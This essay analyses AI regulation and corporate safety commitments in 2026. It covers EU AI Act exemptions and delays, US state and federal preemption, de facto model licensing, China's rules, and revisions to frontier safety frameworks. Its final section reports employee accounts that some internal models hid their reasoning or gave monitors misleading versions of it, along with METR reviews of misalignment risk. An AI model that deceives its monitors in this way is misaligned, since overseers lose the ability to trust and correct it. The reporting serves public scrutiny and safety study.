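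The judges disagree about the Pentagon's motive and about how much control Anthropic has. Lin found that the two limits existed only on paper, because Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the military used Claude. She traced one well-known set of refusals, at a public health agency, to the ordinary commercial version of Claude. But she accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier. An elected government has a good claim to decide how its armed forces fight. That claim is a better justification for ending the contract, which Amodei had offered to help with, than for barring other defence contractors from using the company.

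The penalty was also much larger than the contract. Anthropic told the appeals court it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Any supplier considering a similar limit now has to allow for that risk. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

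Anthropic's two limits, on surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, are narrower than the publicity suggested. Its terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. A system that scored foreigners as possible militants and left an officer to approve each strike would apparently break neither limit.

### Do controls on computing power miss the weapons?

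The United States has tried to keep dangerous AI from rivals mainly by restricting *compute*, the processing power used to train and run models. A 2023 executive order set reporting rules for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and export controls limit sales of advanced chips to China. Gupta and Reddie call the idea behind this approach the "LLM Mirage", after the large language models (LLMs) that need the most compute. They argue that a system's danger depends on what it can do and what its owner intends, and that compute is a poor measure of either.

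Some AI weapons fall far below the compute thresholds. Ukraine's army uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest LLMs, on chips about one-fourteenth as powerful as Nvidia's H200, a high-end AI chip. A dataset of Chinese origin, Zhousidun, helps train software to find the radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers, which also takes far less compute than the thresholds.

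Gupta and Reddie also argue that compute rules are easily changed to serve economic interests. Because the government never defined the harm it wanted to prevent, nobody had to show that the harm had decreased before relaxing a rule. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a broad framework for controlling chips and models. Within four months it announced that it would withdraw the framework, citing the burden on industry. In December the administration allowed H200 sales to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie add that compute rules favour the largest companies, which can afford the compliance costs and help decide what regulators measure.

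This part of the argument treats the interests of big AI developers and the chipmakers that supply them as the same, but they often conflict. Strict export controls reduce chipmakers' sales, even when they protect developers from competition. The events of 2025 are better evidence that commercial interests weakened the controls than that they created them.

The best reply is that governments restrict compute because they can control it. Customs officers can count chips but cannot stop someone from copying a small model or a folder of ship photographs. The largest models also pose dangers that a drone's guidance software does not, such as finding flaws in computer systems on a large scale. A rule that slows those models is worth having even if it does not affect the drones. Gupta and Reddie concede that compute is relevant but object to using it instead of defining and testing the danger.

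One proposal would have independent evaluators test what systems can do, including recognising targets in poor conditions, and adjust export limits to match. Its proponents admit that developers could train models to pass such tests, and that whoever controls the testing could favour some companies. The tests could catch a dangerous small model before a company exports it, but they would not cover an army that builds its own system from its own surveillance data, as Israel reportedly did with Lavender.

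## AI laws that were delayed or carry exemptions

The European Union's AI Act exempts armies entirely. It covers police forces, border guards and private companies, but governments secured exceptions for police and border guards, and most of the duties on companies have not yet taken effect.

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and sets its heaviest requirements for *high-risk* systems. Annex I covers AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as lifts and medical devices. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including screening job applicants, grading students, deciding who gets credit or welfare benefits, and assessing asylum claims. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check training data for bias, test and document their systems, and provide for human oversight.

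Most of the harms described so far fall outside this category. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms to the list, but negotiators left them out of the final Act. Companion chatbots are not on the list either. A company can decide for itself that a listed system poses no significant risk, unless the system profiles people. The Parliament's lawyers objected to the "high level of subjectivity" this left to companies, according to an internal paper quoted in Investigate Europe's *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European artificial intelligence regulation* (2025).

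### Exceptions for police and border authorities

The AI Act bans several kinds of surveillance, but each ban has limits. The wording is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

| Practice | What the Act bans | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Live face recognition in public places | General use by police | Searching for missing people and abduction victims, preventing an imminent threat, finding suspects in listed serious crimes |
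| Emotion recognition | Use in workplaces and schools | Use by police and border authorities |
| Inferring race, religion or politics from faces or other biometric data | Categorising individuals | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data, and categorising it for law enforcement |
| Predicting who will commit a crime | Predictions based only on profiling or personality | Supporting a human assessment that already rests on facts linked to a crime |

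Police also need approval from a judge or independent authority before using live face recognition, though in an emergency they can start first and request it within 24 hours.

Investigate Europe obtained more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors. The documents show which governments wanted these limits. In November 2023 France, Italy, Hungary and four other countries pushed to lengthen the list of crimes that justify live face recognition. The final list has 16 crimes. Greece wanted prisons and border zones left out of any ban. Spain, which already used crime-prediction software, called it "an important tool". France wanted police to be able to search for suspected extremists by a badge or accessory that expressed a religious belief or political opinion.

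Some of these arguments are good, since a live search could find a kidnapped child within hours. But the governments had heard the objections. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, had warned in 2020 that the technology would end anonymity in public places. Alexandra Geese, a Green member of the Parliament, told Computer Weekly that her side had worked for an alternative, a complete ban on real-time biometric surveillance.

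The Act excludes AI used for national security as well as defence, and France gained most from the national security exclusion. Its representative said in November 2022 that the exclusion must stay "at all costs". The exclusion covers only systems used exclusively for such purposes, so a camera network that police also use to find thieves is still under the Act. Investigate Europe therefore goes further than the text when it concludes that police could now freely use AI to watch a climate protest by citing national security. However, the government that runs the cameras is the first to decide what counts as national security.

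Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, points out that the EU's highest court has interpreted the national security exception very narrowly. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, expects the exemptions to matter little because national constitutions still protect people. Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussels replies that oversight usually begins only after a violation, and that the people affected are often unable to complain. Her objection applies especially at borders, where an asylum seeker may never learn that software flagged him.

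Secrecy makes complaints even harder. Companies and public bodies must enter most high-risk systems in a public EU database, but under Article 49 those for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a non-public section. A public entry giving only a system's name, maker and purpose would let researchers count these systems and reveal little about how police run investigations, which they have a reason to hide. Caterina Rodelli of the digital rights group Access Now told Computer Weekly that the secrecy sets "a dangerous precedent". Statewatch's *Automating authority* argues that the EU is also building the infrastructure for "security AI" out of public view.

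### How the high-risk duties were postponed

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2025, 46 executives from companies including Airbus, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral asked for a two-year pause. They argued that complex rules threatened both European AI companies and the ability of other industries to use AI "at the scale required by global competition", according to The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025). *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) also lists Siemens and Philips, which make industrial machines and medical equipment. The American government was also pressing the EU, whose "excessive" regulation Vice-President JD Vance had attacked in February 2025.

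On 4 July, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier ruled out any pause or grace period for the AI Act, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. But on 19 November, the Commission proposed a postponement in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). EDRi and other civil rights groups opposed the proposal, according to the compliance guide *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus (Proposal November 2025)* (2026). The EU's data protection authorities accepted that some preparations were late but were concerned about the delay's effect on fundamental rights.

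The Parliament approved the final version in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). The vote is only a rough measure of support for the delay, because the same package banned AI tools that create sexual images of people without their consent. The package became law on 27 July, six days before the old deadline (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026)).

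The duties for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for Annex I products on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Some systems may never have to comply, because the Act exempts those already on the market when the duties begin unless their makers significantly change the design. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling that model without ever meeting the requirements. Under the old timetable, it would have had to start selling the tool before August 2026 to qualify. Software changes often, so many tools will lose this protection, but the exemption also gives companies a reason to avoid major redesigns. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

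The delay also postpones the reporting of harm. Article 73 requires the maker of a high-risk system to tell the authorities about *serious incidents*. These include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights law. The company usually has 15 days to report after it learns of the incident, but only ten for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*.

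The Omnibus kept August 2026 as the starting date for Article 73, which requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. But it postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, and until they apply, no system is covered by the duty. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, therefore gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the dates when reporting begins. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* describes the duty as a way to detect risks early. For now, European authorities will get no such reports about hiring or benefits software, though developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty.

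### Were there good reasons to wait?

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) gives the official reasons for the delay, which are that standards and guidance were missing and that member states had not yet set up their supervisory authorities. A company that follows a *harmonised standard*, a technical specification the EU has endorsed, is presumed to comply with the Act. Without one, the company has to guess what "accurate" or "sufficiently transparent" means for its product.

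All of this was true, and the Commission was partly to blame. It had to issue guidance on incident reports by August 2025 but was still consulting on a draft that November. Its guidelines on which systems are high-risk were due in February 2026 but were still in draft that July (Paul Weiss, *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

Guessing what a standard will require costs small firms the most relative to their revenue. Suppose compliance costs €200,000 per product and a company must redo half the work once the standard appears. The extra €100,000 is 5% of revenue for a firm with annual sales of €2 million, but trivial for Siemens or Airbus. This is a better argument for helping small firms than for giving the largest companies the same 16 months. The Omnibus already helps small firms separately by letting them file simpler documents and run simpler quality checks.

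The Omnibus postponed even duties that don't depend on the missing technical standards, such as a company's duty to report a death and an employer's duty to tell staff that it is using a high-risk system to manage them. A delay made in good faith should postpone only the duties that do depend on those standards. The breadth of the delay is the best evidence that it served companies' interests as well as solving a practical problem.

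A delay made in good faith should also end when the problem that justified it does. The Commission had proposed that the Annex III duties start six months after it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, or in December 2027 at the latest. The Parliament and the member states chose the fixed date instead, so finishing the standards early will not bring the duties forward. But the fixed date may protect better against capture, because under the Commission's version, companies helping to write the standards could have delayed their own duties by working slowly. Corporate Europe Observatory, a lobbying watchdog, found in 2025 that more than half the members of the main standards committee came from companies or consultancies.

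The standards had already missed their original deadline when Regnier ruled out a pause, so their lateness alone does not explain why the Commission changed its mind. Lobbying and worry about Europe's competitiveness probably contributed. A second postponement after the standards are finished would be much stronger evidence of regulatory capture.

### The fight over state laws in America

The United States has no general AI law, so states write much of the regulation. The largest dispute is over *preemption*, in which federal law overrides state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years without replacing them with federal rules. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision from the bill.

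President Trump then sought some of the same result without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with laws it considered onerous. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit or lost funding may discourage a legislature from passing one. The order's proposal for federal preemption exempted child-safety laws.

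AI companies and investors also spent money on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025. It supports a single national framework for AI and campaigned against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. Anthropic, however, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

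Three large states passed AI laws despite this spending. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, the law Bores sponsored, takes effect in January 2027. According to The Paypers in November 2026, it applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, requires incident reports within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois has a similar law, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

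These three laws apply to only a few very large companies, which can easily afford lawyers in three states. The companies' complaint about a patchwork of state laws is reasonable for small developers, who cannot easily follow fifty sets of rules. The three laws also deal mainly with catastrophic risks. Laws against everyday harms have fared worse in some places. Colorado's 2024 law against discrimination by AI in hiring, lending and similar decisions was due to start in February 2026, but in August 2025 the state postponed it to June 2026.

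Members of Congress who want federal law to override state AI laws now offer some federal requirements for developers in return. A draft bill published on 4 June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would override certain state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). It would require large developers to disclose and reduce catastrophic risks. They would also be audited twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), which reports opposition from labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats.

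The headline about consumer protections may exaggerate the draft's effect. The draft would block state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A law on how employers use hiring software would probably survive. A law requiring companies to train chatbots not to flirt with children is harder to classify, because it concerns both how a company develops a model and how the product behaves. Companies would have a strong incentive to argue in court that such laws target development.

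*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft by Senate negotiators that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block dangerous models. The draft would also override state AI laws.

Anthropic circulated its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web reported that month that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. A company can sincerely want regulation and still write a bill that suits it, so its support for rules in general is weak evidence about any particular clause.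 In August, Public Citizen, a consumer group, accused AI companies of hypocrisy for warning about cyberattacks after blocking regulation (Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026)), though the charge fits some companies better than others.

### Quick action on security

The Trump administration, which wanted fewer state AI rules, acted within days when it saw a threat to national security. In early June 2026, Trump signed an order on the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced models. It called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release, and for a clearinghouse where companies and officials could share information about software flaws. According to Just Security, the order explicitly does not create a licensing system, and the administration would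 have needed authority from Congress to create one lawfully.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. Export controls normally stop sensitive goods from leaving the country, but they can also restrict foreigners' access to technology. A company that doesn't know its users' nationalities may have to withdraw the product from everyone. The models became available again on 1 July.

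On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would initially release GPT-5.6 only to organisations that officials had vetted. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treats this as the sign that the policy reached beyond Anthropic. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October, also describes the system as de facto licensing. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the administration reportedly finished the framework in August but kept it secret.

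Critics dispute the motive for the action against Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that it may have continued the company's feud with the Pentagon over limits on Claude. Revenge is less likely to be the only motive, because OpenAI received the same treatment despite being on better terms with the Pentagon. But the rules are secret, so outsiders cannot check whether officials apply them equally. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes the result as case-by-case intervention without clear rules. The James Madison Institute warns that officials who control a company's access to the market could demand political concessions in return.

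A lack of legal powers cannot explain why the Trump administration acted on AI security but left discrimination alone. The president could use export powers that Congress had already granted, but American law also already prohibited discrimination in hiring and lending. In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases of *disparate impact*, in which a test disadvantages one group without anyone intending it. Biased hiring software usually does its harm this way. There is still an innocent reason to act faster on security, because a model that helps attackers break into a power grid could do irreversible damage.

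### Would regulation lose a race with China?

Opponents of AI rules in Washington often argue that the United States cannot afford them while China is catching up. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) applies the argument to the Trump administration's own limits on new models, which it says could hand Chinese rivals a victory in developing and selling competing ones. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

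1. Rules slow American developers down.
2. Chinese developers face no comparable burden.
3. The slowdown would be large enough to cost the United States its lead.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the harms the rules prevent.

Some rules slow developers more than others. A company that withdraws a finished model for 19 days loses sales and customers, while publishing a safety framework takes a few employees' time. Permits for gas turbines can delay computing power, but identity checks on advertisers and a bedtime limit on Instagram don't slow the training of a new model. The European executives worried instead that rules would slow the use of AI across industry. This is a fairer objection to the high-risk duties, since they apply to the hospitals, banks and employers that use AI as well as to its makers.

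China regulates its AI developers. Since 2022, its recommender systems have had to let users turn off personalisation, an option Meta did not agree to give American teenagers until its 2026 settlement. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions on forbidden subjects. Companies have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025, and that December the government proposed requiring companion chatbots to remind users to take a break after two hours.

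DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, when most of these rules already applied, and it rivalled OpenAI's best public reasoning model on many tests. This shows that AI can progress quickly under binding rules. The Chinese rules may still have slowed the country's companies somewhat, and unlike the American proposals, they are mainly about political content and social order. But America would not be the only country restricting its own AI companies.

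The size of the slowdown matters as well. Suppose American developers are *L* months ahead and a rule permanently reduces their pace by a share *s*, while China's pace stays the same. After *t* months,

lead = *L* − *s* × *t*

A six-month lead lasts 60 months with a 10% slowdown and 25 years with a 2% slowdown. A 30-day review before release shortens the market lead by at most a month, and perhaps doesn't shorten the research lead at all, because the developer can train its next model while officials test the current one. The argument is stronger if AI speeds up AI research, since a small lead could then grow quickly and losing a month would matter more. Even then, it would apply only to rules that slow research at the most advanced laboratories, and those rules are a small part of AI regulation.

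The harm from falling behind China depends on what the lead is for. A military advantage may be worth a great deal, but selling more chatbots abroad than a Chinese company is mainly a commercial gain. Racing is also dangerous if it leads the United States and China to release models they cannot control. The administration itself did not treat the lead as decisive, since it held back American models in June and had already relaxed its limits on selling advanced chips to China. The race is a serious reason to avoid heavy restrictions on training advanced models, but it gives almost no reason to tolerate scam advertisements or biased hiring software.

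### China's exceptions for the state

China regulates what the public can read much more strictly than what the state can watch. The 2023 chatbot rules require content to reflect "core socialist values". They do not apply to systems that organisations develop and use without offering them to the public, so a police force can use a model that no company could legally sell to consumers.

China's privacy rules also make exceptions for public security and state bodies. Since June 2025, businesses that identify people by their faces have generally had to offer them another way to prove their identity. But the 2021 privacy law allows cameras that identify people in public places when public security requires it, and state bodies need not notify people if doing so would hinder their work. In 2022 the UN human rights office described a vast surveillance system, including facial recognition cameras,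 in Xinjiang, where the government had detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims.

The Chinese government has a clear strategic interest in this arrangement, since the rules that restrain companies also help it control public debate. European governments used some similar arguments to write exceptions for their own police. But European police need approval from a judge or an independent authority to use live face recognition. People can also challenge them in court, while Uyghurs flagged by a camera have no independent court to turn to.

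## Safety promises at the leading AI companies

The leading AI companies wrote safety rules for their most advanced, or "frontier", models before any law required them to. In these published plans, called *frontier safety frameworks*, a company names capabilities it would consider dangerous, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and promises to test its models for them. If a model has one of these capabilities, the company must add stronger safeguards before going further. Under the strictest promises, it must pause until it can add them.

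Outsiders can check whether a company keeps its promise once doing so becomes expensive, even though most of the harms in these frameworks have not happened and so have no victims to count.

### What the companies promised and what they changed

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set out a series of AI Safety Levels, each a set of safeguards for more capable models. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The May 2025 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still contained "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. But a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards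 if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The new version separates the safeguards the company plans regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic thinks the industry-wide measures would keep catastrophic risk low, but wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also publishes a roadmap for its own safeguards, but the items in it are "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

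Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model have contained the risk, it will wait until it matches them. Neither promise applies when Anthropic cannot tell what its rivals have. The old rule required the company to show that going ahead was safe, but its obligation to stop now depends mostly on evidence about other companies.

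Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests no longer gave clear results. Claude passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were out before the trials ended. Second, governments had turned from safety towards competitiveness. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the higher safety levels, since the research institute RAND considers the strongest level of security against state hackers "currently not possible".

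The last reason explains why Anthropic might lack the safeguards, but not why it should continue without them, which is the case the pause was meant for. Anthropic argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it loosened the promise before keeping it had become much of a burden. But it did so openly, and it explained why it had chosen not to keep the wording and define the higher levels so that they were easy to reach.

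Smaller amendments had also loosened Anthropic's commitments. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. That May, the month it first activated its third safety level, it decided that the level's security need not stop sophisticated insiders. Previously it had made that exception only for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that biological attacks were more likely to come from outside users who got round its filters. That may well be right, but the timing makes it look as though Anthropic fitted the standard to the safeguards it had available.

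Other amendments only clarified the policy, such as by splitting the threshold for automated AI research into two levels. The 2026 version is also stricter about disclosure. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. Its board must approve the report if the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on what rivals are doing.

OpenAI promised in December 2023 to release only models whose remaining risk it rated medium or lower, and to stop developing any it rated critical. When it revised its framework in April 2025, it added that if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.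 These conditions do limit OpenAI, but the company judges for itself whether it has met them. The condition about overall risk also becomes easier to meet as others create more danger. If several companies each conclude that they add little risk, the combined risk can still become large.

The clause therefore weakened the promise. Fortune (2025) also reports criticism that OpenAI had made it voluntary to test whether its models could spread disinformation.

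Google DeepMind has changed its promises less, partly because they were looser to begin with. In May 2024 it offered to put a model on hold or add other protections if safeguards were not ready, which left it a choice. In February 2025 it said it would "aim to share information" with governments about a model that posed a serious danger it had not dealt with (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to a summary by ConductAtlas, the current version, from April 2026, requires an internal body to approve a *safety case*, a documented argument that a model is safe enough, before broad release. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent comparison of the versions, concludes that the update is an improvement, mainly because of its higher security standard, but that the company still relies on its own judgement with little external accountability.

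### Why two cautious companies may both race

Anthropic blames its retreat on a *collective action problem*, in which each company does what makes sense for itself and all end up worse off. A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose that two companies, A and B, have each built a powerful AI model with unfinished safeguards and can either wait or proceed. The market is worth 12 points. If both make the same choice, they split it equally. If only one proceeds, it gets 10 points and the other gets 2. For each company that proceeds, both companies lose 2 points because of the added risk of disaster. The table gives A's result first.

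| | B waits | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| A proceeds | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

A gains 2 points by proceeding, whatever B does. If B waits, A gets 8 instead of 6, and if B proceeds, A gets 2 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so both proceed and get 2 points each, although both would prefer the 6 they would get if they both waited. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. The public does even worse, because it would suffer in a disaster without getting any of the 12 points.

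A fine of more than 2 points for proceeding early would make waiting the better choice for both. Repetition can also help, since companies release models repeatedly. If B will wait only until A proceeds, A gains 2 points by proceeding now but loses 4 in every later round. A then does at least as well by waiting if it values each round at least a third as much as the one before.

But that condition fails if a company believes that whoever wins the current round wins for good. Anthropic filed the prospectus for its stock market listing in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows the industry, read it closely and concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. A company that believes this has little reason to worry about later rounds.

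The result also depends on how the risks add up. Suppose the first company to proceed creates most of the danger, which takes 5 points from both companies, and the second takes only 1 more from each. If B waits, A gets 6 by waiting and 5 by proceeding, so it waits. If B proceeds, A gets −3 by waiting and 0 by proceeding, so it proceeds. In this case, each company will wait without the threat of a fine if it has good reason to believe that the other is waiting, which outside inspectors could provide.

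Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors suits this second version. But rivals hide from each other the facts that would reassure them. Anthropic allowed METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Redacting such information is sensible when companies are racing, but it also makes the race harder to stop.

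The model leaves out safeguards that barely reduce a company's lead, such as a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons. Anthropic found that it could run its third safety level at reasonable cost and still compete. The race may excuse a company for not pausing for a year on its own, but it is a poor excuse for skipping safeguards like these.

### What evaluators and employees reported in 2026

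In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research as "very low". METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support that rating. According to Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for *misalignment*, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low" in August.

METR's researchers reviewed that rating in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of the safeguards or the training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples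 that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

This was a light review, based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. The finding about capability matters most for the future, since a model that is safe because it is weak becomes less safe as the company improves it.

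On 5 November METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had far more access than for the first. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic also disclosed that its biological-weapons filters had been off for 11 months during 133 million exchanges between Claude and contractors, as Constantin reports. Contractors are easier to vet than the public, and Anthropic's rules had allowed lighter safeguards for trusted users. Still, Anthropic had cited the filters more often than any other safeguard as proof that its policy worked. The disclosure makes the lapse look more like poor oversight than a decision to save money.

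Employees were more alarmed than METR, partly because they had seen newer models. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that many staff no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for monitors. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety. These anonymous sources are a small share of the workforce, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. But the companies' leaders have made similar statements in public. Anthropic's head of alignment wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

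OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost.

Two employees had already left in protest. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", Digital Market Reports wrote. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Giving up a well-paid job is good evidence of sincerity, but weaker evidence about the size of the risk, on which equally informed colleagues disagree. Robinson's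 complaint deserves particular weight because his job required him to know what the safety reports left out.

### When companies held back

The companies have sometimes accepted delays. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company had postponed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve its security. In August, Anthropic had no plans to release a model identified in its risk report only as "Model 2". Under its old policy, the company activated its third safety level in May 2025 without being certain that its model had crossed the threshold, which is how a precautionary promise ought to work.

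Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's record in October against a list of retreats compiled by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Amodei cited the delay of the Mythos model, strict biological filters and support for California's safety law, and argued that Anthropic had given up far more through these than it had gained from the criticised decisions. Mowshowitz accepts that the company gave up a substantial amount, but thinks that other considerations forced it to in several cases.

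These examples count against the idea that Anthropic always puts revenue first. But they do not test the promise it abandoned, because none of them required it to fall behind its competitors for long. Anthropic can also keep using a model that it withholds from customers, and that model may help build the next one.

### Normalisation or reasonable updating?

Each release that goes well gives a company some reason to expect the next one to go well. This may be ordinary learning from experience, or it may be what Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance at NASA, where engineers judged each damaged O-ring against the damage they had already accepted.

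A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Before Challenger, the shuttle had returned safely 24 times. If every flight had carried a 12% chance of disaster, a run that long would still happen about one time in twenty. That calculation also assumes that all the flights were alike, whereas each new AI model is meant to be more capable than the last. A safe record with weak models is poor evidence that stronger ones will be safe, just as launches in warm weather were poor evidence that the shuttle could launch safely in the cold.

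Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an argument of exactly this form: experience with earlier models suggests that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the current ones. Anthropic also draws on experiments with deliberately bad training and on direct tests of the models, and it acknowledges that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly with scale. These other arguments have to be strong enough to stop a release, since NASA's engineers had tests and calculations too. METR doubted that Anthropic's arguments would show if the risk were higher.

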